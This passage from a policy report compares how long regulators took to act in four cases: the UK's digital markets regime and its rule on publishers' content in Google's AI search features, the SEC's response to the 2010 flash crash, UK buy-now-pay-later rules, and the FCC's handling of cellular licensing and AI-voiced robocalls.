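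Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee on communications, called that decision "hard to fathom" because several reviews since 2019 had recommended the same measures, according to the News Media Association's *Baroness Stowell Calls For DMU Legislation 'Without Delay'* (2022). The association represents news publishers, who wanted the law. Landi (2022) reported that a committee of MPs also called in October for the bill "without delay" and warned that some firms were already abusing their dominance.

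The CMA's *Digital markets and the new pro-competition regime* (2022) said not to expect a bill in the 2022–23 session, but the government introduced one on 25 April 2023, before that session ended. Parliament took 13 months to pass it, and the two Houses were still exchanging amendments in the week it became law. The CMA opened its first investigation under the Act almost eight months later.

The Digital Markets Unit was set up in April 2021. According to BusinessCloud, it recruited 60 staff and worked on codes of conduct for companies such as Google and Facebook, but had no power to fine anyone. The UK therefore had staff for almost four years before it had the powers they needed. The early start was partly useful, since the CMA could open its Google investigation as soon as the regime started in January 2025. An agency that starts hiring only when a law takes effect would probably be slower.

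### A product that did not exist in 2019

The first rule concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which gives AI-written answers and lets people ask follow-up questions. Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, ten days before the UK Act became law, and brought them to the UK that August. AI Mode reached the UK in July 2025, while the CMA was still investigating Google.

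Google reported 1.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in spring 2025 and over 2 billion that July. By June 2026 it was reporting more than 2.5 billion, and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, according to *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA. These are the company's worldwide figures, and they don't show how many people chose to use the summaries, because Google added them to a service that people already used every day. When a dominant company does this, a new technology can skip the slow early adoption that would normally give a regulator time to study it.

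Evidence on how many people encounter AI summaries is better for the United States. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the summaries, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle, and people may have clicked less on those anyway. Publishers, however, see the gap as proof that the summaries take their readers.

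The CMA had listed an unfair balance of power between publishers and platforms among its concerns in 2020, so the publisher rule applies an existing concern to a new product. Other parts of the study have had less effect. The study's title refers to digital advertising, but none of the three rules regulates what advertisers pay. UK spending on search advertising rose from £8 billion in 2019 to £15 billion in 2023, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). By July 2026 the CMA had opened four investigations under the Act, covering Google's search service, Google's and Apple's mobile platforms, and Microsoft's business software. None covered Facebook, the study's other main subject.

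### What the publisher rule requires

Google collects web pages for its search engine with a program called Googlebot, and it also uses those pages in its AI products. A publisher that depended on Google for readers could not easily allow one use and refuse the other. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI while keeping them in ordinary search. The requirement covers both training, in which a model learns from the text, and grounding, in which the system uses pages to write and check a particular answer.

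Google must also credit sources clearly, with a way to reach them, and give publishers detailed figures on how people use their content in AI features. It may not penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower in search. The duties apply to what users in the UK see, wherever the publisher is based.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains why the CMA changed the rule after its consultation. The CMA extended the opt-out to fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model) because many publishers feared that Google would use it to get round the rule. It rejected requests for separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google persuaded it to drop a suggestion that the company publish measures of its answers' accuracy, since rivals would not have to do the same.

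A few publishers' groups argued that six months was too long to wait for controls that built on existing systems. Google said that letting publishers opt out page by page needed more engineering work, and the CMA gave it nine months for that part, until 3 March 2027.

In March 2026 Google announced that it was developing new controls, and on 3 June it began testing an opt-out setting in Search Console, its free tool for website owners (Maxwell 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*). The test started with some UK sites, which could opt out six months before Google had a legal duty to let them. Google plans to offer the setting worldwide, so publishers in countries with no such rule may also benefit from the UK's.

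### Can the regime keep up with new products?

The CMA answers that the Act lets it write rules for products that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. The publisher rule covers any feature of Google search that depends on generative AI, and Google must adapt the controls as those features change. On 19 May 2026, two weeks before the rule, Google announced that it would build AI agents into search. The CMA said the rule would apply to those changes too. As technology changes, the CMA can also update its guidance on what the rule means, according to its *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*.

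The dates give this argument some support. Counting from the arrival of AI Overviews in the UK, the publisher rule applied after about 28 months, not 89. Once the regime was running, the CMA took 17 months to open an investigation, designate Google and impose a rule, and only the last four came after it had formally proposed the rule. The CMA could impose another rule on Google search without repeating the designation stage. If Parliament had instead passed a fixed list of duties in 2021, based on the 2020 study, the list would not have mentioned AI summaries.

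However, the regime covers new products only from companies that the CMA has designated. The publisher rule applies to Gemini, Google's chatbot, when it uses pages collected for search, but not to OpenAI. To designate another company, the CMA would have to carry out a separate investigation and show that the company has entrenched market power. A young company in a fast-growing market might not meet that test, however many people use its product.

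Critics who say the regime came too late are right that too much time passed between the report and the bill. Their case is weaker for Google's AI summaries, because the CMA opened its Google investigation only five months after these appeared in the UK. If the regime had started in 2022, the CMA could perhaps have designated Google before AI Overviews arrived and saved about a year.

The more serious criticism is that the rule is too weak because it does not make Google pay publishers. A site that opts out gets no visits from Google's AI features, and a rival that stays in may pick up those readers. One publisher acting alone therefore has little bargaining power, although many acting together might have more. Google had also reportedly threatened to deny its trial payment deals to publishers that opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). The rule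 forbids penalties for opting out, but its examples concern search results, so it isn't clear whether refusing a payment deal would count as a penalty.

Eugene Huang, whose company Prorata sponsored the discussion that Tobitt reported, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but acknowledged that publishers had not got everything they wanted. The CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. In July its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee that the CMA could bring that work forward if the rule did not secure "a fair exchange of value". In 2019, a review of the future of journalism had already recommended codes of conduct between platforms and publishers.

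Google told the CMA that the reporting requirements were burdensome and risked diverting money and staff from innovation and investment in the UK. The CMA kept six-monthly reports for the first year but will require only yearly reports after that, provided that Google is generally complying.

### Developments since June 2026

Google does not appear to have challenged any of the rules in court by early December 2026, although a reader commenting on the CMA's blog that January had predicted years of repeated appeals. Google has no automatic right of appeal and could only ask for judicial review, in which a court looks mainly at whether the CMA followed the correct process, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*.

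The main duties in the publisher rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google's first reports for website owners, in June, showed how often their pages appeared in AI answers. Since 3 December, Google has also had to show how many people in the UK clicked through from those answers (Dobler 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). These figures should give publishers better evidence about lost readers. It is too early to know how many publishers will opt out. The fair ranking rule, which requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria and to warn businesses of important changes, applies from 17 December.

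The CMA proposed a fourth rule in January, to help people choose their search engine on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser. It revised the proposal, consulted on it again in September, and was still analysing the responses on 5 November, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026). The CMA had recommended powers to require choice screens for search engines in its July 2020 report.

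## High-speed trading in the US and buy-now-pay-later credit in the UK

In the Google case, most of the delay came after the CMA had established the facts but before it had the power to act on them. Financial regulators have had similar delays. US regulators explained the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 within five months, but the database they wanted for monitoring such events was not complete until July 2024. In the UK, a review of interest-free instalment credit took about five months, but lenders did not have to follow rules on it until more than five years later.

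### A few firms, most of the trading

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. They hold the shares only briefly and place far more orders than they complete. In the early 2000s they placed less than 10% of orders for US shares. Estimates of their part in US share trading ranged from 60% to 73% in 2009 and had fallen to about half by 2012. These figures are rough because researchers don't agree on a definition of high-frequency trading, and because the early figure counts orders while the later ones count completed trades.

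This adoption rate measures activity, not people. By one estimate, only about 2% of the firms trading US shares in 2009 were high-frequency traders. A survey asking firms whether they used the technique would have found it rare, even though it made up most of the market at the time. Surveys of generative AI have the opposite problem, since they find many users but few assisted hours.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

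On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level and regained most of the loss within minutes. Nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Some shares traded at $1 and others at more than $100,000, according to Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

The SEC investigated together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). Their staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. The final report is dated 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced it the next day in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*.

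The staffs traced the crash to one large sale while traders were nervous. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. Its algorithm, described in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts and quickly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Other traders then spread the fall in prices from futures to shares.

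CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running (CME Group, 2010). But the program was designed to stay at about 9% of volume, so the second figure would have been similar whether or not the sale caused the crash. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce.

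The regulators' 2010 report, finished five months after the crash, explained how the crash spread but did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged him with manipulating the same futures market that day. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

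### Trading halts within five weeks

The regulators acted before the final report came out. The exchanges proposed new trading halts on 18 May, according to HousingWire, and the SEC approved them on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved by 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC (2010) expected the exchanges to begin as early as the next day. Market-wide halts already existed, but the crash had not triggered them.

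The SEC could move this quickly partly because US exchanges write rules for their own markets and submit them to the agency for approval. The exchanges also ran the computers that would carry out the halts. Most importantly, the SEC did not need to know what had caused the crash, because a five-minute pause gives buyers time to return whether the selling comes from error, manipulation or panic.

In September, before the final report came out, the SEC extended the halts to the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies. In 2012 it approved a replacement that stops shares from trading outside a price band that moves with the market.

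### Fourteen years to build a database

The SEC also wanted a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would record every order for US shares and share options from when a customer places it until it is completed or cancelled. The SEC proposed the rule only 20 days after the crash, so its staff had probably been working on it already, although Better Markets says the crash prompted the project.

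| Step | Date | Months since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes the rule | 26 May 2010 | 0 |
| SEC adopts the rule | 18 July 2012 | 26 |
| SEC approves the exchanges' plan | 15 November 2016 | 78 |
| Brokers begin reporting | June 2020 | 121 |
| Exchanges declare the system complete | 15 July 2024 | 170 |
| SEC proposes to take over the system | 20 November 2026 | 198 |

The rulemaking took 26 months, which is ordinary for a significant US rule, so this case would look normal in a comparison of rulemaking times. But after the rule was final, the SEC waited another 12 years, about 85% of the 170 months, before it could use the full system.

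The 2012 rule required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, to jointly design, build and run a database for the SEC. These organisations compete for trades, and they would have to share the cost. They submitted a plan in September 2014 and revised it several times before the SEC approved it.

In January 2017 the exchanges chose Thesys Technologies, a trading technology company, to build the system. They missed their own November 2017 deadline to start reporting. That month Gellasch (2017), the head of an investors' group called Healthy Markets, told Congress that oversight of US markets was "largely disjointed" and that most people would assume the government already had such a system. In early 2019 the exchanges dropped Thesys and gave the work to FINRA.

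Privacy objections changed what the system collects. The original plan required social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. The SEC waived these in March 2020, before brokers began reporting, and waived the names and addresses of US customers in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both waivers permanent and let the exchanges delete most of the customer details already in the system. The American Securities Association, a trade group for brokers that led the opposition, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC had itself recently failed to protect sensitive data, which strengthened the complaint.

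The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2016 forecast of the system's running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025. The designers had underestimated how much trading there would be. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but there were 154 trillion in 2024. Daily price quotes for share options alone rose from about 9 billion in January 2017 to 244 billion in March 2025. Because the data grew more than tenfold while running costs rose more than fourfold, each record cost less than half of what the agency had expected.

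Lawsuits have threatened the finished system, but they came too late to explain the long wait. Investors sued in Texas in 2024, arguing that the SEC had no authority to order the system. The system was complete by July of that year. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for sharing the costs, and the SEC responded that September by relaxing some of the system's requirements to save money. Opponents challenged a newer cost-sharing arrangement in March 2026.

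### What the regulators could not see

Before the audit trail, the SEC asked brokers for records mainly through a system called electronic blue sheets, named after the coloured paper forms it had replaced. The blue sheets cover only completed trades. A trader who places a large order to move the price and cancels it a moment later does not appear in them unless another of their orders goes through. Sarao used this tactic, which is called spoofing.

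Regulators had some order data too. FINRA ran an audit trail, which covered all exchange-listed shares from 2011, and individual exchanges kept their own. Matching these records was slow because they used different formats and often had no common identifier. According to Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction*, dozens of regulators needed four months after the crash to reconstruct a few hours of trading from data that was sometimes inaccurate. The first millisecond-level analysis of all orders, not just completed trades, appeared only in January 2016 (Laughlin, 2016).

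FINRA closed its older audit trail in September 2021 because the new one had become accurate enough to replace it. Regulators therefore had a useful system about 11 years after the 2010 crash, and a complete one after 14 years, in 2024.

Even the complete audit trail covers shares and share options but not futures. The sale that regulators blamed for the crash took place in the futures market, as did Sarao's spoofing. If the audit trail had existed in 2010, the SEC could have seen how the panic spread among shares, but not where it started. Since the privacy changes, the audit trail also no longer identifies customers. Regulators can use a code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but must ask a broker for the name.

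In November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the system itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send it substantially the same data as before, and the agency expects to save more than $100 million a year. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), comments are due by 25 January 2027, and large exchanges and trading firms had supported public funding when the SEC asked in April. Under the proposal, 29 exchanges and associations would no longer manage a system that mainly serves the government, but the system would depend on Congress's yearly budget decisions.

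The proposal would still let most brokers' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds. High-frequency firms can place and cancel many orders in that time, so two brokers' records may not always show who acted first.

### Instalment credit in the UK

Buy-now-pay-later credit lets a shopper split the cost of a purchase into a few interest-free payments, usually at an online checkout. A lender such as Klarna or Clearpay pays the shop straight away and charges it a fee. UK law had long exempted interest-free loans repayable within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments, so these lenders did not need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms.

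UK buy-now-pay-later lending grew from £60 million in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, according to the FCA's *PS26/1* (2026), so on average it more than doubled every year. Figures for the number of users are less consistent.

| Period | Adults who used it | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to early 2021 | 5 million | About 9% |
| 12 months to May 2022 | About 9 million | 17% |
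| 6 months to January 2023 | 14 million | 27% |
| 12 months to May 2024 | 11 million | 20% |

The 2020–21 figure comes from the Woolard Review, described below, and the others from FCA surveys. The January 2023 figure is the highest, although it covers only six months. Those months included Christmas, and the surveys may have asked the question differently, so the later fall may not be real. Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026) gave the size of the market in July 2026 as 11 million, which matches the 2024 survey, so the figure was probably two years old by then.

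Buy-now-pay-later lending in the UK was about £2.7 billion in 2020. By 2024 it had grown almost fivefold while the number of users had roughly doubled, so the average user was borrowing more than twice as much. Counting only users would miss more than half of the growth in lending.

### From the Woolard Review to the first duty

In September 2020 the FCA's board asked Christopher Woolard, until recently its interim chief executive, to review the market for unsecured credit. He reported on 2 February 2021, though the law firm A&O Shearman's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026) dates the report 21 February, probably by mistake. Woolard found that use of buy-now-pay-later products had nearly quadrupled in 2020. At one major bank, more than one in ten customers using them were already in arrears. He called for urgent regulation, and the government agreed the same day.

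| Step | Date | Months since the review began |
|---|---|---|
| FCA commissions the review | September 2020 | 0 |
| Woolard reports | 2 February 2021 | 5 |
| Treasury consults on what to regulate | October 2021 | 13 |
| Treasury consults on a draft law | February 2023 | 29 |
| A new government consults again | October 2024 | 49 |
| The law changes | 14 July 2025 | 58 |
| FCA publishes final rules | 11 February 2026 | 65 |
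| Lenders must obey | 15 July 2026 | 70 |

The 53 months between Woolard's report and the change in the law made up about three-quarters of the total time. The FCA was fairly quick once it had the power. It published its proposed rules four days after the law changed, took comments until 26 September, and finished the rules in under seven months. Lenders then had five months to prepare.

Ministers could remove the exemption with an order, a short legal instrument that both Houses approve without the long stages of a bill. The CMA's new powers over Google, by contrast, needed an Act of Parliament. The government published its final plans in May 2025 and the order became law eight weeks later, so lack of parliamentary time explains little of the delay.

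Politics explains more of the delay. The UK had three prime ministers in 2022 and a change of government in 2024. After the consultation on the draft law closed in April 2023, the Treasury took no further public step for 18 months, and newspapers reported that ministers were thinking of shelving the plan because large lenders might leave the country. In late 2024, 44 months after the review, the new government promised to "act with urgency" (Wiggin, *Buy Now Pay Later*, 2026).

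The FCA had some general powers in the meantime. In February 2022 it used consumer law to make Klarna, Clearpay and two other lenders change contract terms it considered unfair, such as those on returned goods. It could not make lenders check whether borrowers could afford to repay, and borrowers had no general right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman, a free service that settles disputes with financial firms. Both protections began on 15 July 2026. Since then, a lender that offers these loans without FCA permission commits a criminal offence, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), although lenders already in the market could register for temporary permission.

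### The case for having waited

The 2026 rules are probably better than those the UK would have had if it had simply deleted the exemption in 2021. That would have put small checkout loans under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, whose detailed document requirements were designed for larger and longer loans. The 2024 plan removed most of the Act's disclosure requirements for these loans so that the FCA could write its own. The plan also covered only outside lenders, so a shop or dentist that lets customers pay in instalments does not have to register. Since July 2023 the FCA has also had the Consumer Duty, a general requirement for firms to deliver good outcomes to customers, which did not exist when Woolard reported.

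This can justify some of the delay, but not 53 months. The Treasury was already worried in 2021 that applying the whole 1974 Act would be disproportionate, so it could have written the lighter version then. The FCA applied the Consumer Duty to lenders it already regulated, and could have applied it to buy-now-pay-later lenders too. Meanwhile, millions of people borrowed without affordability checks, though nobody has measured how many the checks would have protected.

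The argument for delay is stronger for the audit trail. If the exchanges had met their original timetable, brokers would have sent millions of customers' social security numbers to a single database before the SEC decided that it didn't need them. Brokers did send names and addresses, which the exchanges later had to remove. But the exchanges were late because of contracts and design, so the delay helped only by accident. The SEC could have left out the numbers in 2012 and still had its order data years earlier.

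A temporary trial may be an easier way to avoid getting stuck with a bad rule. US exchanges introduced trading halts in 2010 as a trial that would end on 10 December unless the SEC extended it, and started with 500 companies before adding others. A trial would be harder with credit, because lenders have to build affordability checks and complaints systems, and few would want to do so for a rule that might lapse in six months. It might have worked for simpler duties, such as telling shoppers clearly that they were taking out a loan.

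## The US Federal Communications Commission on mobile phones and AI-voiced calls

Mobile phone companies in the United States couldn't start without the regulator's permission, as buy-now-pay-later lenders had in the UK, because they needed radio frequencies that only the FCC could give them. About 15 years passed between the FCC's first inquiry into cellular phone service and the day a company could sell it, and almost nobody could use it in the meantime. Forty years later, the FCC took 12 weeks to decide how the law applied to phone calls with AI-generated voices.

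### Fifteen years to cellular service

AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, had offered car phones since 1946. One powerful transmitter served a whole city, and each channel could carry only one call at a time, so New Yorkers could wait years for a subscription. A cellular network divides the city into small cells, each with its own weak transmitter. Cells a few miles apart can use the same channel for different calls, and the network passes a call from one cell to the next as the driver moves.

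In 1958 the FCC gave television the frequencies most suitable for mobile phones, and in 1968 it opened an inquiry into taking some of them back. The dates in the table come from Davis's case study *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, written with help from two people who had worked on AT&T's cellular plans.

| Step | Date | Years since opening |
|---|---|---|
| FCC opens the inquiry | 1968 | 0 |
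| FCC sets aside frequencies for cellular service | May 1970 | 2 |
| AT&T submits its technical plan | December 1971 | 3 |
| FCC cuts the frequencies and allows one network per city, run by the local phone company | 1974 | 6 |
| FCC lets other phone carriers apply to run that network | March 1975 | 7 |
| Appeals court upholds the decision | 1976 | 8 |
| FCC permits a trial in Chicago | March 1977 | 9 |
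| FCC starts a new rulemaking | January 1980 | 12 |
| FCC completes rules for two networks per city | March 1982 | 14 |
| Commercial service begins in Chicago | 13 October 1983 | 15 |

Each FCC decision left some group worse off. Broadcasters opposed losing the television channels. Taxi firms and other businesses with their own radio systems wanted the frequencies, and Motorola, which sold most of those systems, argued with AT&T for years over how to design a cellular network. Small companies that already sold mobile phone service sued because they feared AT&T would take over the market. The court upheld the FCC's plan in 1976 but did not decide whether the plan would break antitrust law. It also warned that allowing only one network per city would lead to hearings and appeals in almost every large city.

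The FCC took 20 months to approve even a trial. AT&T applied in July 1975 to run one in Chicago, and its rivals objected. After approval, AT&T needed almost two years to build the network and begin serving 2,000 paying customers in January 1979. The main dispute eased that year, when AT&T proposed two networks in each area, one for the local phone company and one for a competitor.

The FCC still had to choose the companies. It received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets and soon replaced its detailed reviews with lotteries. More than 90,000 applications arrived for markets 91 to 305, many from people who wanted a licence but had no interest in running a network. Cellular networks were already operating in Japan and the Nordic countries when the FCC began taking applications in 1982.

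### What the delay cost consumers

The MIT economist Jerry Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated that the delay cost American consumers close to $100 billion in consumer surplus, the difference between the most that customers would have paid for a service and what they paid. Consumers get none of this benefit while a service isn't on sale.

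Hausman collected prices and subscriber numbers for the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. He then estimated how the number of subscribers changed with price, after allowing for income, population, commuting time, state regulation and the year. A price 10% higher went with about 5% fewer subscribers, an elasticity of 0.51. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the consumer surplus is a triangle, and its area has a simple formula:

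surplus = revenue / (2 × elasticity)

Cellular companies earned about $24 billion a year in the mid-1990s, so the formula gives roughly that amount, which is also Hausman's lower estimate. With a curved line, which assumes some customers would have paid very high prices, he got $49.8 billion.

He then asked how much consumers would have gained in 1983 if cellular service had already been on sale for ten years.

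| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

A 1991 study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley, which Hausman cites, put the total loss at about $85 billion. The two totals are close, but both assume a ten-year delay. AT&T did not submit its plan until December 1971 and later needed nearly two years to build a trial network, so it could hardly have started selling the service before late 1973 even if the FCC had agreed at once. Ten years is therefore the longest delay one can reasonably blame on the FCC. Hausman gives a range of seven to ten years.

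In comments published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that the calculation depends on how many people would have bought the service at prices nobody had ever charged. In the curved version, for example, an elasticity below 1 makes the surplus infinite, so Hausman had to stop counting at the price charged in 1985. Pakes still found the lower estimate believable, because some business customers would surely have paid more than $100 a month.

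Hausman thought that $24 billion was too low and raised it to $31 billion. He said the straight demand line implied that nobody would pay more than $97 a month, although some customers were paying $125. The $97 figure seems to be a mistake. With an average bill of $49 and an elasticity of 0.51, the line reaches zero demand at about $145, which is roughly $97 above the average bill.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, had a stronger objection. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, as Hausman does, that is $72 a month in 1983 and $7 in 1991. Adding $72 to a $49 monthly bill more than doubles the cost, so a price 50% higher is too low an assumption for 1983, and phones would have cost even more in the 1970s. Rosston also pointed out that a faster decision would have given each city a single network, under the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975,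 and a monopoly would probably have charged more. According to GAO, some critics thought even two networks were too few for real competition.

Both men had an interest in the argument, since Hausman had testified for local phone companies in another FCC proceeding. A total in the tens of billions of dollars looks well supported, but $100 billion is probably too high. Hausman's more general point still holds despite the objections. Consumers lose all of a service's value when a regulator keeps it off the market, but only part of it when the regulator lets it start at a bad price.

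### Why adoption could not run ahead

In the other cases so far, regulators were late if millions of people were already using a product when the rules arrived. By that test, the FCC's cellular proceeding was on time. Companies had to obey the terms of their licences from their first commercial customer, so adoption was practically zero when the first duty took effect. That would have been true however long the FCC took, so this test cannot show whether the FCC was slow.

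When a technology needs approval before it can be offered, the number of users therefore doesn't show whether the regulator was slow. It is better to compare the approval date with the date the technology was ready, or with approval dates in countries that moved sooner. Averaging the two kinds of case together would also mislead, because cellular service would add 15 years to the time taken without adding anyone to the number of people left unprotected.

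An approval requirement holds a technology back only in the country that imposes it. While American companies waited for approval, Japanese firms built networks at home and began selling them in the Middle East and the Pacific. By the late 1980s Motorola was the only American maker of mobile handsets with significant success. The FCC had also contributed to this by barring AT&T from making handsets between 1974 and 1981.

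### Twelve weeks for AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Congress did not define "artificial".

On 16 November 2023 the FCC released a notice of inquiry, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), asking how AI might change unwanted calls. It accepted comments until 18 December and replies until 16 January 2024. In the notice, the FCC suggested that the 1991 law covered voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice.

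Less than a week after the replies closed, news broke that New Hampshire voters had received calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to skip the state's presidential primary and "save" their votes for the general election. Investigators traced many of the calls to a Texas phone company, Lingo Telecom, which cut off the customer involved, Life Corporation, according to ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*. New Hampshire's attorney general used the state's voter suppression law to order Life Corporation to stop, and the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls.

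FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel proposed on 31 January to apply the 1991 law to AI voices, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commissioners voted unanimously for the FCC's declaratory ruling (2024) on 2 February. The FCC released it on 8 February, 84 days after the notice of inquiry, and it took effect the same day. The fake Biden calls probably sped up the ruling, but the FCC had been moving towards it since November.

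The FCC's headline for the ruling, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", is too broad, as JD Supra points out, because a company can still use an AI voice if the person it calls has consented. Strictly speaking, the ruling also created no new duty, because the FCC was stating what the 1991 law already required. The time to first duty was therefore either 12 weeks or zero, depending on whether callers had already understood the law correctly.

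### Why interpreting a law is faster than writing a rule

Congress had decided in 1991 that people should not receive calls with artificial voices without agreeing to them, so the FCC only had to decide whether a cloned voice is artificial. The FCC reasoned that it is, because no person is speaking. A federal appeals court had said much the same in 2023. An agency that interprets a law in this way does not have to propose the text of a new rule, take comments on it, or set a later date for compliance.

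Procedure doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. No commenter opposed the FCC's reading of the law on AI-voiced calls, and 26 state attorneys general supported it. In the cellular proceeding, the FCC was dividing up something valuable among companies that could afford to fight for years. An interpretation that cost a powerful industry a lot of money would probably have gone to court too.

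An agency can't use an interpretation to add a duty that the old law doesn't contain. Someone who has agreed to automated calls from a bank may have agreed to AI-voiced ones as well, without knowing it. The caller must say who is responsible for the call but not that the voice is AI. The law also covers only calls that a company makes, so it doesn't cover an AI system that answers a customer's call. Courts may also read the law differently from the FCC, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in a case about faxes under the same Act, that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation.

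### New rules and a request to loosen the old one

The FCC's proposed rule (2024), which the commissioners adopted in August and published on 10 September, was meant to fill some of these gaps. It would require callers to say at the start of a call that they are using an AI voice and, when asking for consent, to explain that it may cover AI calls. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls would be exempt from the consent requirement.

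These proposals raised questions that the February ruling had not addressed. The FCC had to define an AI-generated call, and it asked whether its definition was too broad or too narrow. It also asked whether consent companies had collected over many years would still be valid, what the disclosures would cost small businesses, and whether a special tone would work better than a spoken warning.

Replies were due in October, but Saunders and Carter (2024) filed theirs for four consumer and privacy groups on 15 November. The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. If it has not, the proposal has been pending for 816 days since publication, about three months longer than the FCC's average in O'Connell's data. The change of president in January 2025 may have slowed the rulemaking.

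In 2026 the FCC considered a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, to let political groups make unsolicited calls to cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI ones. Rouzer (2026) reported in September, in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, that the FCC had called for public comments on the request and that the National Consumer Law Center had urged people to oppose it. Swenson (2026) reported, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, that the request was still pending on 7 October and that the FCC could decide as soon as late that month.

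The Club for Growth says the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the current rules restrict free speech. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply. But the 1991 law lets officials act against a call made without consent, without having to show that it was deceptive, and political callers would no longer face that risk. If the FCC can apply an old law to AI within weeks, it may also be able to exempt a whole group of callers from that law almost as quickly.

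### Approving first or correcting later

The best argument for prior approval is that a regulator has the most influence before a product is on sale. Customers don't yet depend on it, and companies that want to start selling have a strong reason to cooperate. The FCC required trials of cellular networks before it allowed commercial service, adopted technical standards that let the same phone work on competing networks, and settled on two networks per city instead of one. Changing any of this later would have meant replacing equipment that people had already bought. Prior approval also prevents harms that no later penalty can undo. Enforcement could stop the company behind the New Hampshire calls from making more, but it couldn't restore the vote of anyone who had stayed home because of them.

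The best argument for correcting problems later is that the harm from delay goes unnoticed, because few people complain about lacking a service they have never used, while those harmed by a bad product may complain. In the early 1980s AT&T predicted about 1 million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996. Even a regulator who carefully weighed the harm from delay in 1975 would have badly underestimated it. Rivals can also use the approval process to keep a competitor out, as Motorola and the small phone companies did when they opposed the Chicago trial.

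The FCC's treatment of voicemail shows how a regulator can overlook this cost. In 1981 it refused to let AT&T offer voicemail as part of its ordinary phone service because it feared AT&T would recover some of the cost through regulated phone bills. Local phone companies launched the service in 1990, and Hausman estimated that it was worth $1.27 billion a year to consumers. He says the FCC never compared that benefit with the harm it was trying to prevent. Rosston replied that the FCC might have been using the refusal to push phone companies to open their networks to competitors, which could have been worth more.

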